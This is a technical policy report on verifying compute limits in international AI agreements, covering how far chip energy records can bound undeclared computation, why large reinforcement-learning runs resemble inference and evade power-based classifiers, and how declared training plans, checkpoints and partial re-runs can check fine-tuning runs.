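In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could be consistent with a perfect energy record. On the chip they tested, it was a large share of the chip's total computing capacity, unless the verifier had a lot of other information.

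### Why one energy record fits many amounts of work

Their model of a chip's power at time t is

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each one takes. P₀ is the overhead power the chip draws even when it isn't calculating. If r and P₀ were fixed, the verifier could find the number of operations by subtracting the overhead energy from the total and dividing by r. But both vary, and r varies a great deal.

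How tightly energy records bound the amount of computation depends most on the number format. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives the energy of one multiplication on a 7-nanometre chip as 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 16-bit numbers and 1.31 with 32-bit numbers.

The energy used per operation also depends on the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which an A100 multiplied matrices of the same size, filled with either one fixed value or random values. With random values, the chip drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, so each operation took about 74% more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that this happens because random data make more bits flip between 0 and 1 from one step to the next.

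A higher clock speed also raises the energy per operation, because it requires a higher voltage, and the energy rises with the square of the voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured most of these effects on an A100 by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Changing only the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the data altered it by a factor of 1.88, and changing where the chip stored the data altered it by only 4%. They couldn't control the clock speed, so they took the factor for voltage, about 1.5, from the literature.

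An A100 that used one kilowatt-hour could have performed anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the verifier knows that the chip used only 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸, but the upper bound is still about twice the lower one.

### The largest amount a record can't exclude

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy record cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same time at its peak rate in the declared format. If β is 0.1, the verifier can't rule out undeclared computation of up to a tenth of that peak capacity.

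Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could possibly explain, so any uncertainty about the declared work leaves room for something else:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{min}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{min}}\,C_{\text{max}}}$$

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each declared operation might have taken, and r_min is the least energy an undeclared operation could take. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and C_max is the machine's capacity over the whole period.

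The second limit is that undeclared work also needs time on the chip:

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1-h)\,\gamma$$

The factor γ is the peak rate in the undeclared format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. An A100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so γ can be 2, and β can exceed 1.

The true β can't exceed the smaller of these limits. More declared work means more uncertainty about its energy use, but less time for anything else. The worst case for the verifier is the intermediate amount of declared work at which the two limits are equal.

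For an A100 doing declared work in a known 16-bit format, they meet when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and each undeclared operation takes at least 0.51. At that utilisation, the uncertainty about the declared work's energy contributes 0.90 to β. The 41-watt uncertainty in the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. Unfortunately for the verifier, an ordinary, well-run training job has a utilisation close to 42%.

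This calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every quantity takes its most unfavourable value at once, which might never happen on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested actual runs on a second A100. They compared honest ten-second runs with runs containing undeclared work, and counted a run as passing if its energy was no higher than an honest run's could plausibly be. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

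For this chip, the real worst case appears to lie between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure isn't completely safe, because an operator who controls the clock speed could make the energy per operation vary more than it did in the experiment. The lower figure probably overstates how much useful work could go undetected, because the undeclared operations in the test took only about 0.54 picojoules each, and the same energy would have powered about a fifth as many operations in a real language model.

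### What it takes to reach 0.059

A verifier with more information can rule out more. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The clock speed, the memory use, and how much energy the declared work takes when re-run | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work takes at least as much energy per operation as a measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
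| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips gives the largest reduction in absolute terms, by replacing a wide range of possible values for energy use with a measured one. But this is of little use unless the verifier also knows the clock speed at the operator's site, because β otherwise stays at about 1. A power meter doesn't measure clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing it is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might work, because a circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency.

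The verifier's chips must also use nearly the same energy as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s differed by no more than 2–3%, and the β of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Nobody has measured the difference between other kinds of chip. If that difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator. For the third, Kimpson and colleagues measured two configurations of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, running on real text. Each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, five times their earlier minimum, which came from multiplying zeros. Multiplying zeros produces nothing of value, so a higher figure is reasonable. But they don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy as these two examples, and a verifier can't check undeclared work that it can't observe.

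About 70% of the final β of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If a trusted instrument measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

All these figures also assume that the declared work took place. They come from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter. An outside meter would add its own errors, and one measuring a whole building would also include cooling and electrical losses. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to a site with many chips.

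### From one chip to a site

Applying these figures to a site of H100s is therefore only a rough guide. A site with 10,000 of them has a peak 16-bit capacity over 30 days of

$$10{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 2{,}592{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Multiplying this by β gives the computation that would remain unaccounted for. The table does the same for a site with 100 chips.

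| β | 10,000 H100s for 30 days | 100 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 0.34 | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 × 10²² |
| 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 0.030 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

Even with β at 0.059, the larger site could have done 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, which is fifteen times MIRI's post-training limit. To rule out a single run above that limit, the verifier would have to account for 99.6% of the site's capacity.

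This result doesn't depend much on how heavily the chips were used. The figure of 0.059 assumes that a machine's declared work uses an unrealistic 97% of its capacity. At 40%, the energy formula gives about 0.048, which still leaves twelve times the limit.

At the 100-chip site, the same β leaves 1.5 × 10²² FLOP unaccounted for, or 15% of the limit. The check could therefore rule out a prohibited post-training run there, but not a run that needed approval under MIRI's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. Above about 660 chips, the check could no longer rule out a prohibited run. If it used only the energy record and the number format, that point would come at 34 chips.

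Those numbers are for 30 days. Over a longer record, random errors in the meter average out, but the unaccounted-for computation keeps growing because β is a share of capacity. Over a year, 54 chips would be enough to reach the post-training limit, even with β at 0.059.

Energy records are more useful for the higher thresholds in other proposals. At the 10,000-chip site, 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training. At a site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a β of 0.059 would leave about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. That is far too much for MIRI's agreement, but only a sixth of the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

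### Why power can identify training but not measure it

These results are compatible with the success of the power-based tests, which use different information from the same measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp classified 97% of traces correctly, and Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised large training runs in their simulated building. A classifier relies on a pattern, such as the dip in power at each weight update, which can be clear whether each operation takes one picojoule or two. An estimate of the amount of computation uses the total energy, so the same difference changes the estimate by a factor of two.

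Conversely, the undeclared work that passed the energy test at 0.41 might well have failed a test of its pattern, since Kimpson and colleagues compared only total energy. Kimpson's single-chip monitor, for example, raises an alarm at almost any work unlike the declared work, however little energy that work uses.

The test a verifier needs depends on what the site is allowed to do. If the site may only serve users, any training breaks the rules, so detecting a power pattern characteristic of training is enough. If it may also fine-tune models up to a limit, the verifier must determine whether training exceeded that limit. Classifying workloads by their power patterns helps little with this, and energy records are sufficient only at small sites.

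Combining the two might help somewhat. The formula for β ignores changes in power over time because it allows the energy per operation to vary freely from moment to moment. Real chips can't change their power or clock speed arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled those limits could probably rule out more, though nobody has yet calculated how much.

### What other measurements could add

A verifier could also avoid energy and count how long the chips were busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a method that assumes the declared work ran efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours it should have taken:

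$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

Any remaining chip-hours need an explanation, but honest operators don't all use their chips equally well. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and a company achieves 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours will appear unaccounted for. At the 10,000-chip site, that fifth could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation, so this method has much the same problem as the energy record. The paper suggests that the verifier could help operators run their work more efficiently, or combine this method with a search for unexpected patterns in power use.

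*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests comparing a compute estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's size and data. A large disagreement would be a reason to investigate. But if utilisation could be between 30% and 50%, the hardware estimate for 100 H100s over 30 days ranges from 7.7 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which includes values above and below MIRI's limit.

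Memory checks like the one Monfared and colleagues tested could show whether there was room in memory for an undeclared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the memory could be filled with model weights instead of random numbers. Using the declared model's weights would avoid wasting memory. Full fine-tuning of a large model would be hard to fit into the remaining memory, but the check would be weaker against LoRA, which needs less memory.

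Recording the traffic between chips would reveal more about what they are calculating than energy records do. But a single recording device could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to keep only random samples. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Traffic in and out of the site is easier to handle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that calculates a short fingerprint of everything that crosses the site's boundary. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. It can later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work to check whether it produces the same results.

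If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so the method suits large sites, where the energy record is weakest.

However, undeclared computation is a separate problem from false records. An operator could train a model without sending anything out, and Cankaya and colleagues say that their device doesn't directly prevent this. The device is meant to stop the results from leaving through the monitored cables. That would be a serious obstacle to taking out a complete 32-billion-parameter model, which occupies 64 gigabytes in 16-bit format. It would be less of an obstacle to taking out the results of a small fine-tuning run, since the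 rank-1 LoRA that Thinking Machines Lab trained for an 8-billion-parameter model would take up only about 6 megabytes.

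## Large reinforcement learning runs and their resemblance to inference

Although Wang and colleagues' best RL run cost eight dollars, the largest RL runs now rival pretraining in scale. Outsiders would almost certainly notice the number of chips these large runs use, but much of the computation is inference, which most proposed rules permit.

### From a few per cent of pretraining to most of the total

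DeepSeek made R1-Zero, released in early 2025, by applying RL directly to its pretrained V3 model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this RL took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining computation. NVIDIA used 140,000 H100 GPU-hours on the RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates was less than 1% of the pretraining computation. Khatri and colleagues, a group from Meta and several universities, used over 400,000 GPU-hours on the newer GB200 chip to study how RL scales, including 100,000 on a single run.

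Frontier companies disclose less. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that it used ten times as much computation on o3's reasoning training as on o1's, but it gave no absolute figures. Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL took about as much computation as pretraining. If RL made up half of Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, it used 2,500 times MIRI's post-training limit. At 10% utilisation, that would have taken 200,000 H100s nearly five months.

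Other companies seem to have been slower to scale up post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much computation as its pretraining, and that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen team was about 5% in January 2026. These are outside analysts' estimates, so they are much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's chip-hours.

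Cursor, the programming-tool company that shares Colossus 2, has done the most additional training relative to the size of its base model. According to Digital Applied, a marketing agency, Cursor used more computation to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model. Cursor's *Composer* page puts additional training and RL at 85% of all the computation behind the later Composer 2.5, with the other 15% coming from its open-weight base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

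The 85% includes continued pretraining on code, so RL's share is unknown, but all of it is post-training in the sense that Cursor was training an existing model. Moonshot reports pretraining Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters in use per token, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, its own training took at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 170 times MIRI's post-training limit and more than five times the computation used to train the base model. That ratio would be far above the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines.

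Epoch AI notes that larger RL runs need a lot of testing and a large supply of good tasks, which take time to design, so chips aren't the only constraint on this growth. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make tasks automatically, in which an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model being trained has to restore it so that the program passes its tests again. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

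### The same run in FLOP and in chip-hours

R1-Zero's chip-hours convert to FLOP in the usual way. The H800 has the same peak rate as the H100, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for RL. At the lower end, the run comes to

$$100{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.05 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and at the upper end to 7.1 × 10²². Either way, the run that made reasoning models famous would have been legal under MIRI's agreement, though it would have needed approval and monitoring.

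Epoch AI's earlier estimate for R1, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP or a fifth of pretraining compute, now looks several times too high. Even if the chips ran at their peak 16-bit speed throughout, 100,000 H800-hours would provide only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A rule written in chip-hours could give the opposite result. At 40% utilisation, which is reasonable for pretraining, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours. If a regulator set the limit there, R1-Zero would have exceeded it by a wide margin, because its chips ran well below their peak rate for so much of the time.

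Khatri and colleagues' figure of 3.75% is a ratio of chip-hours, since Epoch AI calculates that pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million H800-hours. Measured in FLOP, the RL added only 0.5–2% to the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ used in pretraining.

Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of computation because chips differ in speed. A GB200 can do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H800, so the largest run in Khatri and colleagues' study could have involved far more computation than R1-Zero's in the same number of chip-hours.

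| RL run | Chip-hours | Computation at 5–20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | 1.8–7.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 (H100) | 2.5–10 × 10²² FLOP |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 (GB200) | 4.5–18 × 10²² FLOP |

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP falls inside the last range, so a verifier who knew the exact number of chip-hours couldn't tell whether that run was legal. A limit set in H100-equivalent hours would correct for the type of chip and require no guess about utilisation. But it would loosen as engineers learned to keep chips busier during RL, because they could then do more training in the same number of hours.

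### How much capability the computation buys

Whether developers keep enlarging these runs depends partly on how much capability they gain from them. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that RL is a very inefficient way to turn computation into capability. His argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show its AIME score rising with the amount of RL and with the amount of inference computation used to answer each question. Using 100 times as much inference computation raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The published curve for o3 has a similar slope.

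In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord had given a theoretical reason to expect this. During most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL on a task that the model either passes or fails, a whole attempt gives at most one bit. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is about 30,000 times less information per token. Ord concedes that the comparison may mislead, because learning whether an attempt succeeded can be much more valuable than learning the exact wording of a comment on a web page.

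In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the evidence was thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord was reading slopes off a few points. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, their recommended method, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times. Epoch AI acknowledged that the experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs, so the results show only that the slope can change a lot.

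Khatri and colleagues describe the effect of RL with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and R_C is the share it solves after computation C. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

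In these experiments, most design choices changed how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Using higher-precision numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same problems and model. A regulator who knew only the FLOP count would miss that improvement. The experiments mostly used a small model on mathematics problems, so frontier runs may behave differently.

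Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that large RL runs do more than make existing abilities reliable. RL raised both the model's average success rate and the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts.

The gains were narrow, though. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, it scored 73.7%, compared with the 73.0% Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. This fits Ord's suggestion that RL makes models very good at the tasks they are trained on without the broad improvement that comes from pretraining.

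The two positions imply different weaknesses in a treaty. If Ord is right, further large gains from RL will need runs too big to hide, and developers will rely more on inference, which training thresholds don't count. If methods keep improving as Epoch AI expects, a fixed limit on RL will allow more capability every year. The evidence for the second weakness is firmer, because Khatri and colleagues measured such improvements directly.

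### The parts of an RL system

Pretraining is one large job on one kind of chip. An RL run is several different jobs that depend on each other, and Composer 2 is one of the best-documented examples:

1. One group of chips runs the current version of the model, which makes several attempts at each task.
2. Ordinary processors provide the environments, the simulated computers on which the model edits files and runs commands. They also run the tests that score its work.
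3. A second group of chips takes the scored attempts, does the forward and backward passes, and updates the weights.
4. The system sends the new weights to the first group, and the cycle repeats.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the inference, explain how these parts worked together. Each rollout is a complete programming session that might have 50 turns and take five to ten minutes or longer. One training step takes five to fifteen minutes, whereas a step in a very large pretraining run typically takes about a second.

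Running the environments itself takes substantial computing. Each is a separate virtual machine that can run a full set of programming tools, including a browser. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of them in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second. Mathematics tasks need much less computing, because a short program can compare the model's answer with the right one.

### How much of the run is inference

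If the developer trains on every rollout, inference accounts for only a quarter of the total FLOP, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. Cassano calls it a "myth" that RL needs far more inference than training, and says that with perfectly efficient software, a developer would need only one chip for rollouts for every three used for training.

In practice, generating text uses the chips' arithmetic units poorly, so it takes up much more of the chips' time than of the FLOP. Dzhulgakov says that the conventional design gives about two thirds of the chips to inference. That is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but a simple calculation supports it. If the chips achieve utilisation u_g while generating and u_t while training, the share of chip time that goes to generating is

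$$\frac{2/u_g}{2/u_g + 6/u_t}$$

The table assumes 30% utilisation for training and that the developer uses every rollout once.

| Utilisation while generating | Share of chip time spent generating | Utilisation of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 67% | 13% |
| 2% | 83% | 7% |

Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% for the whole run therefore implies that generating rollouts takes between 50% and nearly 90% of the chip time. Discarding some rollouts would raise that share. So a verifier who checked a random chip at a random moment in an RL run would probably find it doing inference, even though most of the arithmetic is training.

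### Runs that never pause and span several sites

In the simplest RL system, the training chips wait for the rollouts to finish, then the generating chips wait for the new weights. Dzhulgakov says this leaves half of the capacity idle.

Large runs avoid the waiting by working asynchronously. The generating chips continually start new attempts, and the training chips update the weights whenever enough scored attempts have arrived. A generating chip may receive new weights in the middle of an attempt, so different versions of the model write the beginning and the end. The drawback is that the model learns partly from attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself. Khatri and colleagues found that such a system reached about the same performance ceiling as an older design while using less computation. It worked best when the training chips could get up to eight updates ahead of the generating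 chips.

The chips that update the weights and the chips that generate rollouts no longer have to stay synchronized, so they can be in different buildings. Cursor ran all of Composer 2's weight updates on one cluster but spread the rollouts over smaller clusters in the United States and Europe. The run used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Cursor did this because large clusters are hard to find. Chips that generate rollouts also don't need fast connections to thousands of others, and they can be of different types and ages. When few customers were using Composer 1.5, Cursor moved some of the chips serving it to generating rollouts for Composer 2.

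The distant clusters need new weights after every step, and the whole model takes up about a terabyte. But each RL step changes the weights only a little, so Cursor sends just the differences, which compress to "a handful of gigabytes". Five gigabytes every ten minutes averages about 70 megabits per second, which a good home internet connection could carry. (In the interview, Dzhulgakov gives a compression factor of about 20, which would mean 50 gigabytes and ten times the traffic.)

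The capacity of the site where the weights are updated is therefore a poor measure of the size of an RL run. If two thirds of the chips generate rollouts elsewhere, an inspector who measured only that site would count a third of the run's chips.

### No published classifier seems to cover RL

The generating chips in an RL run only do inference, so a classifier would have to catch the training chips. These ought to be easier to identify, but nobody seems to have tested a published classifier on them. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's study nor Gargiulo and Kulp's lists RL. The undisguised training runs in the first are 180 of ordinary supervised training, 224 of training split across several chips and 42 of LoRA. The second recorded full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update.

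The high detection rates in these studies may not apply to large RL runs, because weight updates can be even further apart in RL than in a large pretraining run. If Composer 2 updated its weights once per step, a five-second recording like Gargiulo and Kulp's would have only about a 1 in 60 to 1 in 180 chance of including an update. Even Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows would usually not include one.

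Large reinforcement learning runs are also hard to detect with a building's power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method detects a rhythm of about one cycle per second, but a reinforcement learning step that takes five to fifteen minutes repeats hundreds of times more slowly. Shorter cycles within each step might still show up, but only some of the run's chips would produce them.

Smaller RL systems often alternate between rollouts and updates on the same chips. The closest published tests used training that the operator had deliberately mixed with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected nearly all the full fine-tuning mixed in this way, but their mixture alternated between training and inference within five seconds, whereas an RL system may generate for minutes before it trains.

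A small experiment could narrow this gap. Wang and colleagues ran their RL on two chips for a few hours, and anyone with a current probe could record a similar run, but recording a large asynchronous run would require a company's cooperation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as fine-tuning and longer reasoning at inference become more powerful.

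### What else could give an RL run away

The repeated weight transfers are probably the most distinctive trace. A company that serves a finished model can leave its weights unchanged for weeks, while the generating chips in Composer 2's run received new weights every few minutes. The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would cover these transfers if the run spanned several sites. If the whole run were in one building, the transfers would stay inside it, and the verifier would need to monitor the building's internal network.

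The data going back to the training chips is also unusual. In each of about 60 layers, Kimi K2.5 has 384 "experts" and uses eight of them for each token. Small rounding differences can make the training chips use different experts from the generating chips, which disrupts learning. Cursor's generating chips therefore send a list of the experts they used for every token in every layer. This adds roughly a kilobyte per token, compared with about four bytes for the text. A chatbot's users have no use for this information, but other developers may not send it during reinforcement learning either, so its absence wouldn't rule out a reinforcement learning run.

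RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the generating chips receive each prompt many times. Khatri and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem, and Dzhulgakov mentions up to 128. This repetition would be obvious in the request logs, but a verifier would need the operator's permission to read them. It also would not prove that the operator was running RL, because some services generate several answers to a question and choose the best.

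Heavy CPU use is weaker evidence. Cursor runs its training environments on the same system as its customers' cloud agents, which also edit files and run tests in virtual machines, so the two look much alike from outside. A training run on mathematics problems might hardly use CPUs.

Verifiers could also examine companies' spending on RL environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell them, and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, which often cost about $20,000 each. Such purchases would show that a company was preparing to do RL, but not when it would do it or how much, because it can reuse an environment for later models. Companies that make their own tasks, as Cursor does, would leave fewer purchase records.

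An inspector might also ask who is paying for the inference. In an ordinary RL run, the requests come from the developer's own software, so a site that generates billions of tokens a day for no customers needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as safety testing or the company's own use of its models.

Evidence that chips are serving paying customers doesn't rule out RL, because the customers' sessions can serve as the rollouts. Cursor also trains Composer on its users' sessions, treating signs of satisfaction or annoyance as the reward, and releases an updated model several times a day. Cursor reports that in one test this made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. The method can only improve a model that is already good enough for people to use, and Cassano describes it as inefficient for now. But every rollout in such a run is also a service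 that somebody bought, so no measurement of the chips generating the rollouts could separate RL from paid inference.

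## Telling a prohibited fine-tuning run from a permitted one

Suppose two companies each fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s for ten days, using the same program, settings and amount of text. One is training its model to summarise patients' histories from hospital records, and the other wants its model to be better at AI research. An agreement permits the hospital run and prohibits the research run.

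At 40% utilisation, each run takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP and draws about 90 kilowatts. Both would need approval under MIRI's agreement, but neither would exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP on its own. A perfect classifier would label both as training, and it would be right both times. What separates them is information that neither a power meter nor a chip's telemetry records:

| | Hospital run | Research run | Where the evidence is |
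|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An open-weight model, as released | The same model after earlier RL | The weights at the start |
| Data | Clinical notes and summaries | Solved problems in AI research | The training files |
| Earlier post-training | None | 9 × 10²² FLOP | Records of previous runs |
| Purpose | Helping doctors | Designing better training methods | The data, the company's plans and its staff |

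The two models have the same size and structure, so the chips do the same operations in the same order even though the weights and the text differ.

If the limit covers all training since pretraining, the earlier post-training counts too. The research run then brings its model's total to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and breaks the rule even if its data are harmless. But a meter that measures this run can't measure a run that finished last year at another site.

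The purpose of a run is even harder to determine. A software company might train on many of the same problems as a prohibited run to improve a coding assistant, and its model might get better at AI research as a side effect. A rule therefore has to prohibit something an inspector can check, such as training on certain data or reaching a certain test score. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a separate unsolved problem, because a developer could obey a technical limit and still produce the model it was meant to prevent.

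### Checking what the operator declares

The verifier can require the operator to declare what a chip is doing and then check the declaration, rather than guess from outside. Baker and colleagues divide the check into two questions: whether the operator did what it declared, and whether the declared work follows the rules. The second question is needed because an operator could accurately declare a prohibited research run and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules.

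A useful declaration of a fine-tuning run includes the starting weights, the data, the program and its settings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this a training plan, and calls the record that builds up during the run a training transcript. Inspectors can examine the plan before training starts.

The operator gives the verifier a hash of each part of the transcript during the run, so that the verifier can detect any later rewriting. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one word of the file changes the code, but the code reveals practically nothing about the contents. Hashing takes little compute. It proves that the operator had a particular file at a particular time, but not that the file describes what the chips did.

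To check that, the verifier needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state. For full fine-tuning, each one contains a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimiser's two running averages. That takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 384 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Saving one every hour for ten days would fill about 92 terabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way for the operator to store less. At the end of each pass through the data, the operator combines the hashes of that pass's checkpoints into a single code and publishes it. A random number generated after publication then determines which segments of the run the verifier will check, so the operator can't prepare only those segments in advance. The operator keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.

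### Re-running part of the run

For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the declared data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the operator's next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch as

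$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

where W with index i − 1 is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W with index i is the operator's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. The formula divides the distance between the two results by the average distance that the weights moved. An honest segment gives a value near 0. If the two results lay equally far from the start but in directions at right angles, the error would be about 1.4. The verifier has to choose a cutoff, and a stricter one catches more false segments but also rejects more honest ones.

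If a verifier repeats part of a training run and the result matches the developer's checkpoint, that is good evidence that the declared data and program lead from one checkpoint to the next. The computation required is proportional to the share of the run that the verifier repeats. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that verifiers can't normally repeat everything, because it would take as much computation as all the original runs and developers wouldn't want to hand over their data and weights.

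Sampling catches large lies much more reliably than small ones. Suppose the hospital run has 240 one-hour segments and the verifier re-runs 12 of them. The verifier has a 73% chance of picking at least one false segment if 24 are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. That one segment represents 64 chip-hours, about nine times as much as the entire s1 run, which nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few pieces of data.

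They therefore add a cheaper test that the verifier can apply to every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{unseen}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where L is the prediction error on the document and the other term is the average error on unseen text. In experiments on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters, M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the document, and then faded. The verifier can take a small sample of the text that the operator says it used in each segment and see whether M rises at the right time. This also gives an estimate of how much of the declared text the operator skipped. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

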